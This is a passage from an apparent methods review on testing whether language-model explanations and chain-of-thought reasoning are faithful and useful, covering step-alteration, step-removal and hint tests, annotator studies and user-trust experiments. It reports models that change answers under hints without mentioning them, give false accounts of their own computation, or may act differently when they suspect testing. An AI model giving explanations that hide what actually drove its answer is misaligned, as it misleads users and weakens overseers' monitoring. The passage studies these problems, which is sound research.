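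The choice of predictor also matters, because a strong one may predict well without an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models predict how other models would answer edited yes-or-no questions. Written explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger one, which was already the more accurate of the two without them. The predictors could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. Explanations also helped the people in the study.

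The same explanation can help one predictor and mislead another. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in writing, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A tester should therefore use predictors who know about as much as the intended users. If the predictor is a program that knows more about medicines than home carers do, an explanation that would help the carers could look worthless. For the same reason, the CHIVE result does not show that the three tools would be useless to a person.

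The cases also affect the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves improved predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, while Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement from the explanations of models they had not trained. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, because the earlier study tested classification decisions about data in tables and theirs tested unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations.

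CHIVE selects its cases heavily. The researchers started with 4,433 claims about Gemma and kept those with a concrete cause, a reproducible effect and an edit that changed only one thing. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims, which left 1,294. The tools gave no uplift on the full set either, so this selection does not explain the result. But the full set had already passed through earlier steps that favour surprising and fairly frequent behaviours. For example, if a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, a claim that an edit removes it cannot count as true, because the rate would change by less than the required 50 percentage points. The findings may not apply to rarer behaviours, or to those with several causes that no single edit can isolate.

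### Predicting behaviour and describing computation

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model works, as Claude's false account of its addition did. A prediction test can expose a false explanation only if the true one predicts something different. In another case from CHIVE, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The edit changed the show's position but not its fame, so it could test which mattered more. Before running a prediction test, a tester should write down the most plausible rival explanation and include edits for which the two explanations predict different results.

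An explanation can be true even if it does not improve predictions. As Chen and colleagues note, a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer. The tools in the CHIVE study may have described the model's activity accurately but left out which parts of the prompt affected its behaviour. That information may not be recoverable from the activity alone. The researchers did not test tools that trace connections between parts of the network or tools that change its activity, so their result does not extend to those methods.

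Anyone who can run the model can also make the edit and see what happens without an explanation. Explanations matter more when no clean edit exists, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a tool fails on questions with checkable answers, that is a bad sign for using it on questions without them. It is reasonable, by default, not to rely on such a tool alone, though the two kinds of question may depend on different information inside the model.

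## Testing written reasoning on easy and hard problems

With a chain of thought, testers can edit the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Researchers also add hints to the question to see whether the reasoning mentions them, and ask people to judge whether the steps lead to the answer. All three are often called faithfulness tests, but the same reasoning can pass one and fail another.

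Suppose a tester asks the model that advises home carers whether a patient can take a cold remedy along with paracetamol tablets. The tablets provide 3,000 mg of paracetamol a day, each dose of the remedy adds 500 mg, and the daily limit is 4,000 mg. The model assumes four doses of the remedy a day, reaches 5,000 mg and answers "unsafe". The tester then adds to the question that a pharmacist thinks the combination is safe. This time the model assumes one dose, reaches 3,500 mg and answers "safe", without mentioning the pharmacist.

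To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, the tester changes the total in the second piece of reasoning to 4,500 mg and lets the model continue. If the model then answers "unsafe", its answer depended on the text. The hint test gives a worse result, because the pharmacist's opinion changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the opinion. An annotator who saw only the second piece of reasoning would probably accept it, because its arithmetic is correct and its conclusion follows.

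### Altering a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured dependence in Google's Gemma-2-9B on three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains reasoning puzzles. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps of reasoning.
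2. Alter one step, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Let the model write the rest, and compare its new answer with the original.

In one example, the model had added 3 apples to 5 and got 8. The researchers changed the 3 to 7 and the total to 12. The model could then continue with 8 without mentioning the mistake, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue with 12 and give a wrong answer.

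The table shows how often three models gave a wrong answer after an alteration, with their normal accuracy on each set of questions in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the altered text led to more wrong answers on the sets that were harder for the model. But the alterations also differed. The researchers changed numbers or operations on GSM8K, whereas on MMLU and BBH they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The low rate of wrong answers on GSM8K might therefore have come from a weaker kind of alteration.

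To distinguish between the two explanations, Jia and Mu tested Gemma with both kinds of alteration on GSM8K and on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BBH.

| Alteration | Wrong answers on GSM8K | Wrong answers on BBH arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statements in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma went wrong more often on the harder problems with either kind of alteration. The kind of alteration also mattered, at least on hard arithmetic, where it made a difference of 45.9 percentage points. In a statistical model the researchers fitted to 28,584 altered cases, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of alteration for 0.8%. This probably overstates the role of difficulty. The statistical model treats four groups of tasks as points on a difficulty scale, so any other difference between the groups, such as answer format, also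 counts as difficulty.

Comparing subjects within MMLU avoids this problem, because every question has four options and the researchers used the same alterations throughout. Altered steps led Gemma to wrong answers 7.5% of the time on high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% of the time on college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

The BBH figure in the first table is probably too high, because automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations from the three sets, two annotators judged 0% of the answers wrong for GSM8K, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BBH. Under the original labels, 44% of the same BBH answers were wrong. The annotators' figures rank the three sets in the same order as the table, but the sample is small. The scoring fault affected answers in words or letters, so it should not have affected the arithmetic problems.

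A model's accuracy also doesn't determine how much its answers depend on its written reasoning. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was close to Gemma's on BBH, yet altered steps misled Llama much less often. The DeepSeek model got most GSM8K problems wrong, but on those it had got right, it rarely followed an altered step. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training in reasoning, which may have taught it to check its work. Another possible reason is that they altered only the numbered steps this model writes after its main block of thinking, and it may have relied on those steps less.

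### What a changed answer means

If the answer stays the same, the text may still have mattered. The model has access to the question and the earlier steps, so it may redo the altered sum correctly. The test shows that the model could reach the same answer despite the error in that line.

A changed answer can also mislead, because a model that can barely solve a problem might go wrong after any interruption, whatever the altered step contained. As evidence against this, the researchers found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the words the alteration had introduced. On BBH, however, the share was only 1.7%, compared with 0.8% when the model ignored the alteration. A more direct control is to reword a step without changing its meaning. If 15% of answers changed after harmless rewording and 40% after a false statement, the false content would account for 25 percentage points.

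Testers also need to alter easy and hard problems at the same relative position. Across the three sets, Gemma went wrong 33.5% of the time after an early alteration and 22.5% after a late one. Adding 1 to a number misled the model about as often as doubling it, so testers can use small errors that look more like a model's own mistakes.

Drawing conclusions from whether the model ignored or corrected an error is risky. The researchers used a language model as a classifier to tell these apart, and rewording the classifier's instructions changed the share of "ignored" cases from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of wrong answers stayed the same.

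### Removing a step

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and ask the model to answer again. The necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence alone, and the sufficiency score is the share of sentences that are enough to recover the original answer. The method costs $1 to $2 per model per task and works on models available only through a company's servers.

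The researchers tested 16 models. GPT-5.4 had a necessity score of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive and 8.8% on GSM8K. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answer less than 2% of the time on medical exam questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.3% on the reviews and 87.5% on GSM8K. The researchers conclude that most leading models write reasoning they don't use, and that the main exception is models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

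The low scores don't establish this, because reasoning can be redundant. If two sentences each say that a review is negative, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4's score of 0.001 would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which they consider implausible. But they base this on the claim that with *k* independent lines, the necessity score can be at most 1/*k*. By that claim, a score of 0.001 means that *k* is at most 1,000, not at least 1,000, so two lines would be enough to explain it.

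The high scores look doubtful for a different reason. Given a film review and one sentence of its own reasoning, o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. The task has two possible answers, so guessing would match the original about half the time. The score is far lower, most likely because many replies were missing or unreadable and were counted as changed answers. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% when asked for a verdict on reviews without any reasoning, which may have the same cause. Testers should report missing replies separately, especially on hard problems, where long reasoning may use up the available space before the model answers.

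The task had no consistent effect on the scores. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 39.8% on the reviews and 91.3% on the maths problems, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 16.5% on the reviews and 1.4% on the maths problems.

A smaller experiment suggests that conflicting evidence can make a model depend more on its written reasoning. The researchers wrote one-sided reviews and mixed ones, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Claude Opus's necessity score was 3% on the one-sided reviews and 35% on the mixed ones, compared with 7% on arithmetic problems that required several steps in order. Removing one side of a balanced argument would plausibly change the verdict. But a mixed review may also have no clear right answer, in which case any small change could alter the verdict, so this experiment needs the rewording control too.

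### Adding a hint

Altering or removing text cannot reveal what the model left out. Testers look for such omissions with hint tests. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The professor's opinion in Hase and Potts's training experiment was a hint of this kind.

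The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Young (2026) in *LIE TO ME*. The study used questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation doesn't show that it is complete.

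Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 300 MMLU questions and all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

The new rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier one. The new hints were more explicit, the criterion for counting a hint as acknowledged was broader, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A tester therefore can't compare results on an easy set from one study with results on a hard set from another.

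How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and an answer taken from the answer key without permission 79.4% of the time.

The scoring method also mattered. The rates above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words, sent unclear cases to three other models, and gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model might mention the professor and then claim to have worked out the answer independently. A word search would count that response, but a judge looking for reliance would not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young says the ranking of models remained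 stable.

Users may also see less than the tester does. In a rougher word-based count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. If a product hides the reasoning, testers learn little from that reasoning about the explanation users receive.

### Hints on hard questions

All 12 models were less accurate on GPQA than on MMLU, but their overall rates of acknowledging hints can't show whether they did so less often on GPQA. The six most accurate models acknowledged hints in 77.7% of cases on average, compared with 59.6% for the six least accurate. This is weak evidence that models acknowledge hints less often on questions they find harder, because the models also differed in their training, which may explain the gap.

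Comparing easy and hard questions within one model is better, but it requires correcting for guessing. Suppose the model guesses at random among four options each time it sees a question. It has a 3/4 chance of first picking an option other than the hinted one and a 1/4 chance of then picking the hinted one, so about 19% of its answers would switch to the hinted option even if the hint had no effect.

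The hint would not have influenced the answer in those 19 cases, but the test would count them as omissions. If the hint changed 38 other answers and the model's reasoning mentioned this every time, the measured rate would be 38 out of 57, or 67%. On easy questions, where the model seldom guesses, the same behaviour would score close to 100%.

A tester can estimate how many answers switch by chance by asking the questions again with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. The tester can then subtract the number of answers that move to the same wrong option from the original count. Chance switches can happen even when the model is set to always choose its most likely next word, because any added sentence can change which word is most likely.

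### Asking annotators about the steps

In *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts on language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The experts were told to ignore whether the answer was correct and look for signs that the reasoning did not reflect how the model reached its answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, followed by arguments that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others.

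Reasoning was labelled unfaithful more often on very easy and very hard problems than on medium ones. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, the rate was 18.18% for easy problems and 38.25% for hard ones. Shen and colleagues say that models tended to justify a ready-made answer on easy problems, and to skip steps or contradict themselves on hard ones. They don't explain in the text how they graded difficulty or give a rate for medium problems, so it is hard to judge how much higher the rate was for easy problems than for medium ones.

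Wrong answers may account for some of the rise in unfaithful reasoning on hard problems. Across all four subjects, the annotators labelled the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. If a model got 10% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones wrong, these rates would make its reasoning unfaithful on about 26% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, even if difficulty had no effect of its own. Comparing only correctly answered problems would remove this effect.

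Jacovi and Goldberg raised a deeper objection, that people cannot see from an explanation what caused the output. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would pass the annotators' test because its steps are complete and lead to the answer. The annotators can also reject reasoning that seems sound. In one example, a model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. It explained that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the conclusion follows from the word's origin.

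The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not settle, so the figure doesn't show how often two people would agree independently. Annotators who agree may also lack the knowledge to judge the reasoning. Someone who understands language models but not biology, for example, may be unable to tell whether a skipped step is a real gap or something a biologist would consider too obvious to write.

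Shen and colleagues also compared the labels with a dependence test, which inserts mistakes into the reasoning and counts an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. For Llama 3.1 8B, the kappa between the two methods was 0.54 on algebra problems but 0.02 on biology questions, where they agreed hardly more often than chance. The researchers use the labels as the standard and consider the dependence test unreliable on biology, but errors in the labels could equally explain the disagreement.

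### How dependence can rise while faithfulness falls

Gemma's answers depended more on its reasoning when questions were hard, but annotators also found fault with the reasoning more often on hard problems. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different properties of the reasoning. Altering a step tests whether the text influences the answer. A hint test examines whether the text reports what influenced the model. Annotators judge whether the steps form an argument they can follow.

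When a model can't work out a hard problem all at once, it may need to write down intermediate results. Changing one of those results then changes the answer, even if the text doesn't explain where the result came from. In the paracetamol example, the answer depended on the total of 3,500 mg, which the model had reached through an assumption it made because of the pharmacist. Similarly, if the model writes down a correct total without the working, an annotator may object to the gap even though the rest of the solution relies on the total.

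On easy problems, by contrast, a model may have computed the answer before it writes anything and then add a textbook solution. Annotators would find no gaps in the solution, but altering a line of it would not change the model's answer. A claim that written reasoning becomes "more faithful" or "less faithful" as problems get harder therefore means little unless it specifies which test was used.

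### Hard for the model or hard for the reader

Jia and Mu graded difficulty by the model's accuracy, which may not match what readers find difficult. Gemma was less accurate on high-school physics than on clinical knowledge, and altered steps misled it more often on physics (35.2% of the time, compared with 18.4%), but a physics student would probably find the physics questions easier. Changed numbers misled Gemma most on the BBH arithmetic problems, where a reader with a calculator could check every line.

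Problems that are easy for the model and hard for the reader are more worrying. GPQA Diamond questions are now like this for leading models and lay readers. If the pattern found in Gemma and Llama holds for leading models, their answers may depend least on the written reasoning when readers have little else to judge them by. It may not hold, since Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Claude Opus's low necessity score on medical questions fits the pattern, but redundant reasoning would produce the same score.

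To find out, a tester can use the grid of questions described earlier, which grades difficulty separately for the intended users and for the model. Running the dependence and hint tests on questions that are equally hard for the users but vary in difficulty for the model would show how difficulty for the model affects the results. Reversing the comparison would show whether the reasoning differs on questions that only the users find hard.

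The written reasoning may also be hard to read. Participants in a rating study judged DeepSeek R1's reasoning the hardest to follow, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Before studying whether written reasoning helps users spot wrong answers, a tester should therefore check that users can follow it, for example by asking them to restate the main steps.

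## Running a study with users who cannot check the answer

To find out if written reasoning helps readers decide whether to accept an answer, a tester has to show people answers they cannot check, some of them wrong, and record which ones they accept. Showing that the answer depends on the reasoning doesn't establish this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran such a study with difficult exam problems in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Most of their design is worth copying, but their results are easy to misread.

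### Choosing the people and the questions

The first step is to find participants who can follow an explanation but can't solve the task. Anyone else either doesn't need the explanation or can't use it. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. One problem is to evaluate an integral. Someone who took maths at school may follow some of the algebra in a solution without being able to solve the problem themselves.

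The second step is to decide in advance what share of the AI's answers will be wrong. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered incorrectly. If the AI had nearly always been right, there would have been few mistakes to study. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which makes the groups easier to compare. The other four were chosen at random from a larger set, so the results depend less on a few unusual problems.

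### Comparison groups, pay and unaided ability

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the problem and R1's answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments after R1 had answered, so they can't be direct reports of R1's reasoning. The study therefore tests whether explanations are useful rather than whether they are faithful.

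The answer-only group is the baseline for measuring uplift. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises an earlier medical study for leaving out such a group. That study compared anaesthesiologists who had an AI's warnings and explanations with anaesthesiologists who had no AI at all, so the warnings alone might have produced the whole improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues also recommend a placebo, such as an explanation made of random features, to test whether an explanation's content matters or just its presence. Palod and colleagues did not include a placebo.

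Participants also need a reason to judge carefully. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in such studies, advises researchers to decide which behaviour they want to reward before they set a bonus. Palod and colleagues paid participants $3.00 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. Over eight problems, the expected bonus would be $1.00 for someone who guessed every time and $1.20 for someone who was right 60% of the time. An extra 20 cents is a weak reason to read eight long reasoning traces, so a larger bonus per judgement would be better.

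Finally, the tester needs to know what participants can do without the AI. Before showing the AI's answer, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Only those who said they knew it immediately then gave their own answer, so the study did not directly measure how often the others would have been right.

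Asking everyone to answer first would fill this gap but could change how they respond to the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on people who received an AI's recommendations. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. People may be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. It is safer to measure unaided accuracy in the pilot that grades the questions.

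### Three ways to measure trust in wrong answers

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Palod and colleagues mainly report false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The two can differ. Suppose a home carer sees 100 answers about medicines, half of them wrong, and accepts 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The carer's overreliance rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%, and false trust is 20 out of 60, or 33%.

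Now suppose only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong and the carer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The carer accepts 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Overreliance is still 40%, but false trust has fallen to 4 out of 76, or about 5%. Researchers therefore can't compare false trust between studies with different shares of wrong answers.

Neither measure shows whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, because anyone can reduce both by accepting less. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates this ability from a general willingness to say yes. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice by calling it a hit when someone accepts a right answer and a false alarm when someone accepts a wrong one. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate, sensitivity (*d′*, pronounced "d-prime") and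 response bias (*c*) are, in the form given by *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 76% becomes 0.71. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, however many they accept. A negative *c* means the person tends to accept answers, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject them.

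### Calculating sensitivity for the five groups

Palod and colleagues do not calculate *d′*, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted (*H*) and the share of wrong answers rejected (1 − *F*), which gives *F* = *H* + 1 − 2 × accuracy. The group with reasoning traces accepted 76.0% of right answers and judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, so it accepted 0.760 + 1 − 1.208 = 55.2% of wrong answers. Its *d′* is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58.

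The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last three are calculated from them here.

| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | All answers judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
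| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 60.4% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The paper also directly reports how often participants accepted wrong answers, in a table that seems to count slightly different numbers of participants. The rate was 54.2% for the answer-only group, 54.0% for reasoning traces and 46.9% for two-sided arguments. Using these figures gives *d′* values of 0.16, 0.57 and 0.54, so the comparison hardly changes.

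Participants shown reasoning traces and those shown two-sided arguments were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The main difference was that participants with traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, while those with two-sided arguments accepted 57.3%, the same share as the answer-only group.

Which type of explanation is better depends on how often the AI is right and which mistakes do more harm. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided arguments. However, someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly. If accepting a wrong answer could injure a patient, while rejecting a right one only led to a phone call to a pharmacist, two-sided arguments would be the better choice.

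### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. They say only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures for traces don't fit this description well. Participants with traces accepted 15.1 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group did, but only 1.9 points more of the wrong ones. If the traces had only made people more willing to accept answers, acceptance would have risen for both. Keeping *d′* at 0.19 and moving *c* to −0.42 gives about 70% acceptance of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, so accuracy would have stayed at about 54% instead of reaching 60.4%.

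The phrase suits one-sided arguments somewhat better. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.1 points, although they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.1. The researchers are also right that traces didn't help people catch mistakes, since participants who saw them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The traces seem to have made people more willing to accept right answers, which requires some information about which answers are right.

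The two-sided arguments may have worked differently. For the integral, which R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the answer mostly listed mistakes someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, without showing that R1 had made any of them. If the objections to wrong answers were more specific, readers could have used that difference to judge whether an answer was correct. The study did not test this, but a tester could by having experts rate how specific the objections are.

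### How many participants the study needs

The difference in accuracy between the trace group and the answer-only group is 6.6 percentage points. With about 200 judgements in each group, the standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance between repeated studies, is:

√(0.538 × 0.462/200 + 0.604 × 0.396/200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points

The observed difference is about 1.3 standard errors. Even if traces had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, almost one time in five. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against the phrase "not informative".

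The paper's tests compare each of the other groups with the two-sided group, so none compares traces directly with answers alone. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (*p* = 0.933). The answer-only group had significantly lower odds of a correct judgement than the two-sided group (28% lower, *p* = 0.032). But the paper also reports this comparison as a simple difference of 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0, which includes zero.

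The two results disagree because the first comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and between questions. The model's interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.97. Calculating the ratio directly from the reported percentages gives 0.74, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.11. This adjustment would not normally make the interval so much narrower, so the significant result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

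The clearest difference in judgements was between one-sided and two-sided arguments. When the AI was wrong, the odds that participants accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided arguments (*p* = 0.017). However, this was one of 12 comparisons of how the groups judged answers, and it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

A tester can avoid this uncertainty by calculating the sample size in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *D* between two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many judgements:

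*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *D*²

For 53.8% and 60.4%, *n* is about 880, or 110 participants judging eight answers each. Measuring overreliance takes more participants because only the wrong answers count. Detecting the difference between 55.2% and 46.9% would take about 565 wrong answers per group, or about 140 participants judging four each.

Even these numbers are too low, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. A trusting participant may accept all eight answers, which gives less information than one judgement from each of eight people. If the correlation between a person's judgements is 0.05, the tester needs 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many participants, which raises 110 to about 150. Recruiting more people would help more than giving each participant more questions, which could also tire them.

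### Results by familiarity and perceived helpfulness

The tester can use the question about familiarity to check that participants could not verify the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants judged correctly.

| What participants saw besides the answer | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
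| Reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

In the answer-only group, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI well, and the others did no better than guessing. The selection therefore worked for most of the questions, and the last two columns are the relevant ones for users who can't check. Among people who might have solved the problem, two-sided arguments gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust. Among those who could not solve it, traces did best on both measures, with false trust of 43.9% versus 45.9% for two-sided arguments. This is also evidence against calling the traces uninformative, but each figure uses only part of a group's 200 judgements, so gaps of a few points mean little.

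The researchers also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But the arguments came from a model that had not produced the answers, so this rating measures how plausible an explanation seems rather than how faithfully it describes the AI's reasoning.

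Participants had accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. Palod and colleagues infer that finding a trace helpful leads people to believe the answer. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so someone who had just rejected an answer may have been less inclined to call its trace helpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that agreement with the model's answer influenced people's trust most, even when the reasoning was flawed.

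A more informative follow-up is to ask participants where the mistake is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a design in which researchers insert errors at known steps and ask participants to choose the faulty step. This distinguishes people who found the mistake from people who rejected the answer for another reason.

### Lay participants and practitioners

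Exam problems and online participants allow large groups, random assignment and known answers. But people at work have experience and deadlines, and they can often ask a colleague. Their decisions may also have different consequences. The AIhub article *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of fraud detection that tested explanations under conditions much closer to real work. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran it on an online retailer's transactions.

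The retailer's model gives every transaction a risk score. The system approves those with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and human analysts review most of the rest, where the model is least certain. The analysts also found these cases hard, and caught just under half of the frauds when they saw only the transaction data. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They could approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

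Three of the conditions used feature attribution methods to list the six features that most influenced the score. Two placebo conditions listed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per transaction | Accuracy | Revenue lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
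| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The times include ten minutes for each transaction that an analyst passed on. The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their decisions further, and two of the three explanation methods made them significantly slower. Random features did about as well as the real explanations. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with the three methods.

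Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved every one would have been correct about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that would be lost to mistakes. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300 and blocking a genuine one costs it $80.

An earlier study with the same analysts shows how much the design can matter. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected transactions so that half were fraudulent and used accuracy as a main measure. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the data alone, 51.0% with the score and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The score seemed to reduce accuracy and the explanations seemed to restore part of it, although the improvement from explanations was not statistically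 significant. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of 15 points, so it was too small to reliably detect an effect of this size.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have judged badly when half of the transactions were fraudulent. That is plausible, but the later study also changed the sample size and the analysts' choices, so it can't show which change mattered. Palod and colleagues' study could have a similar problem. A tester can check for this by repeating part of such a study at the AI's real error rate.

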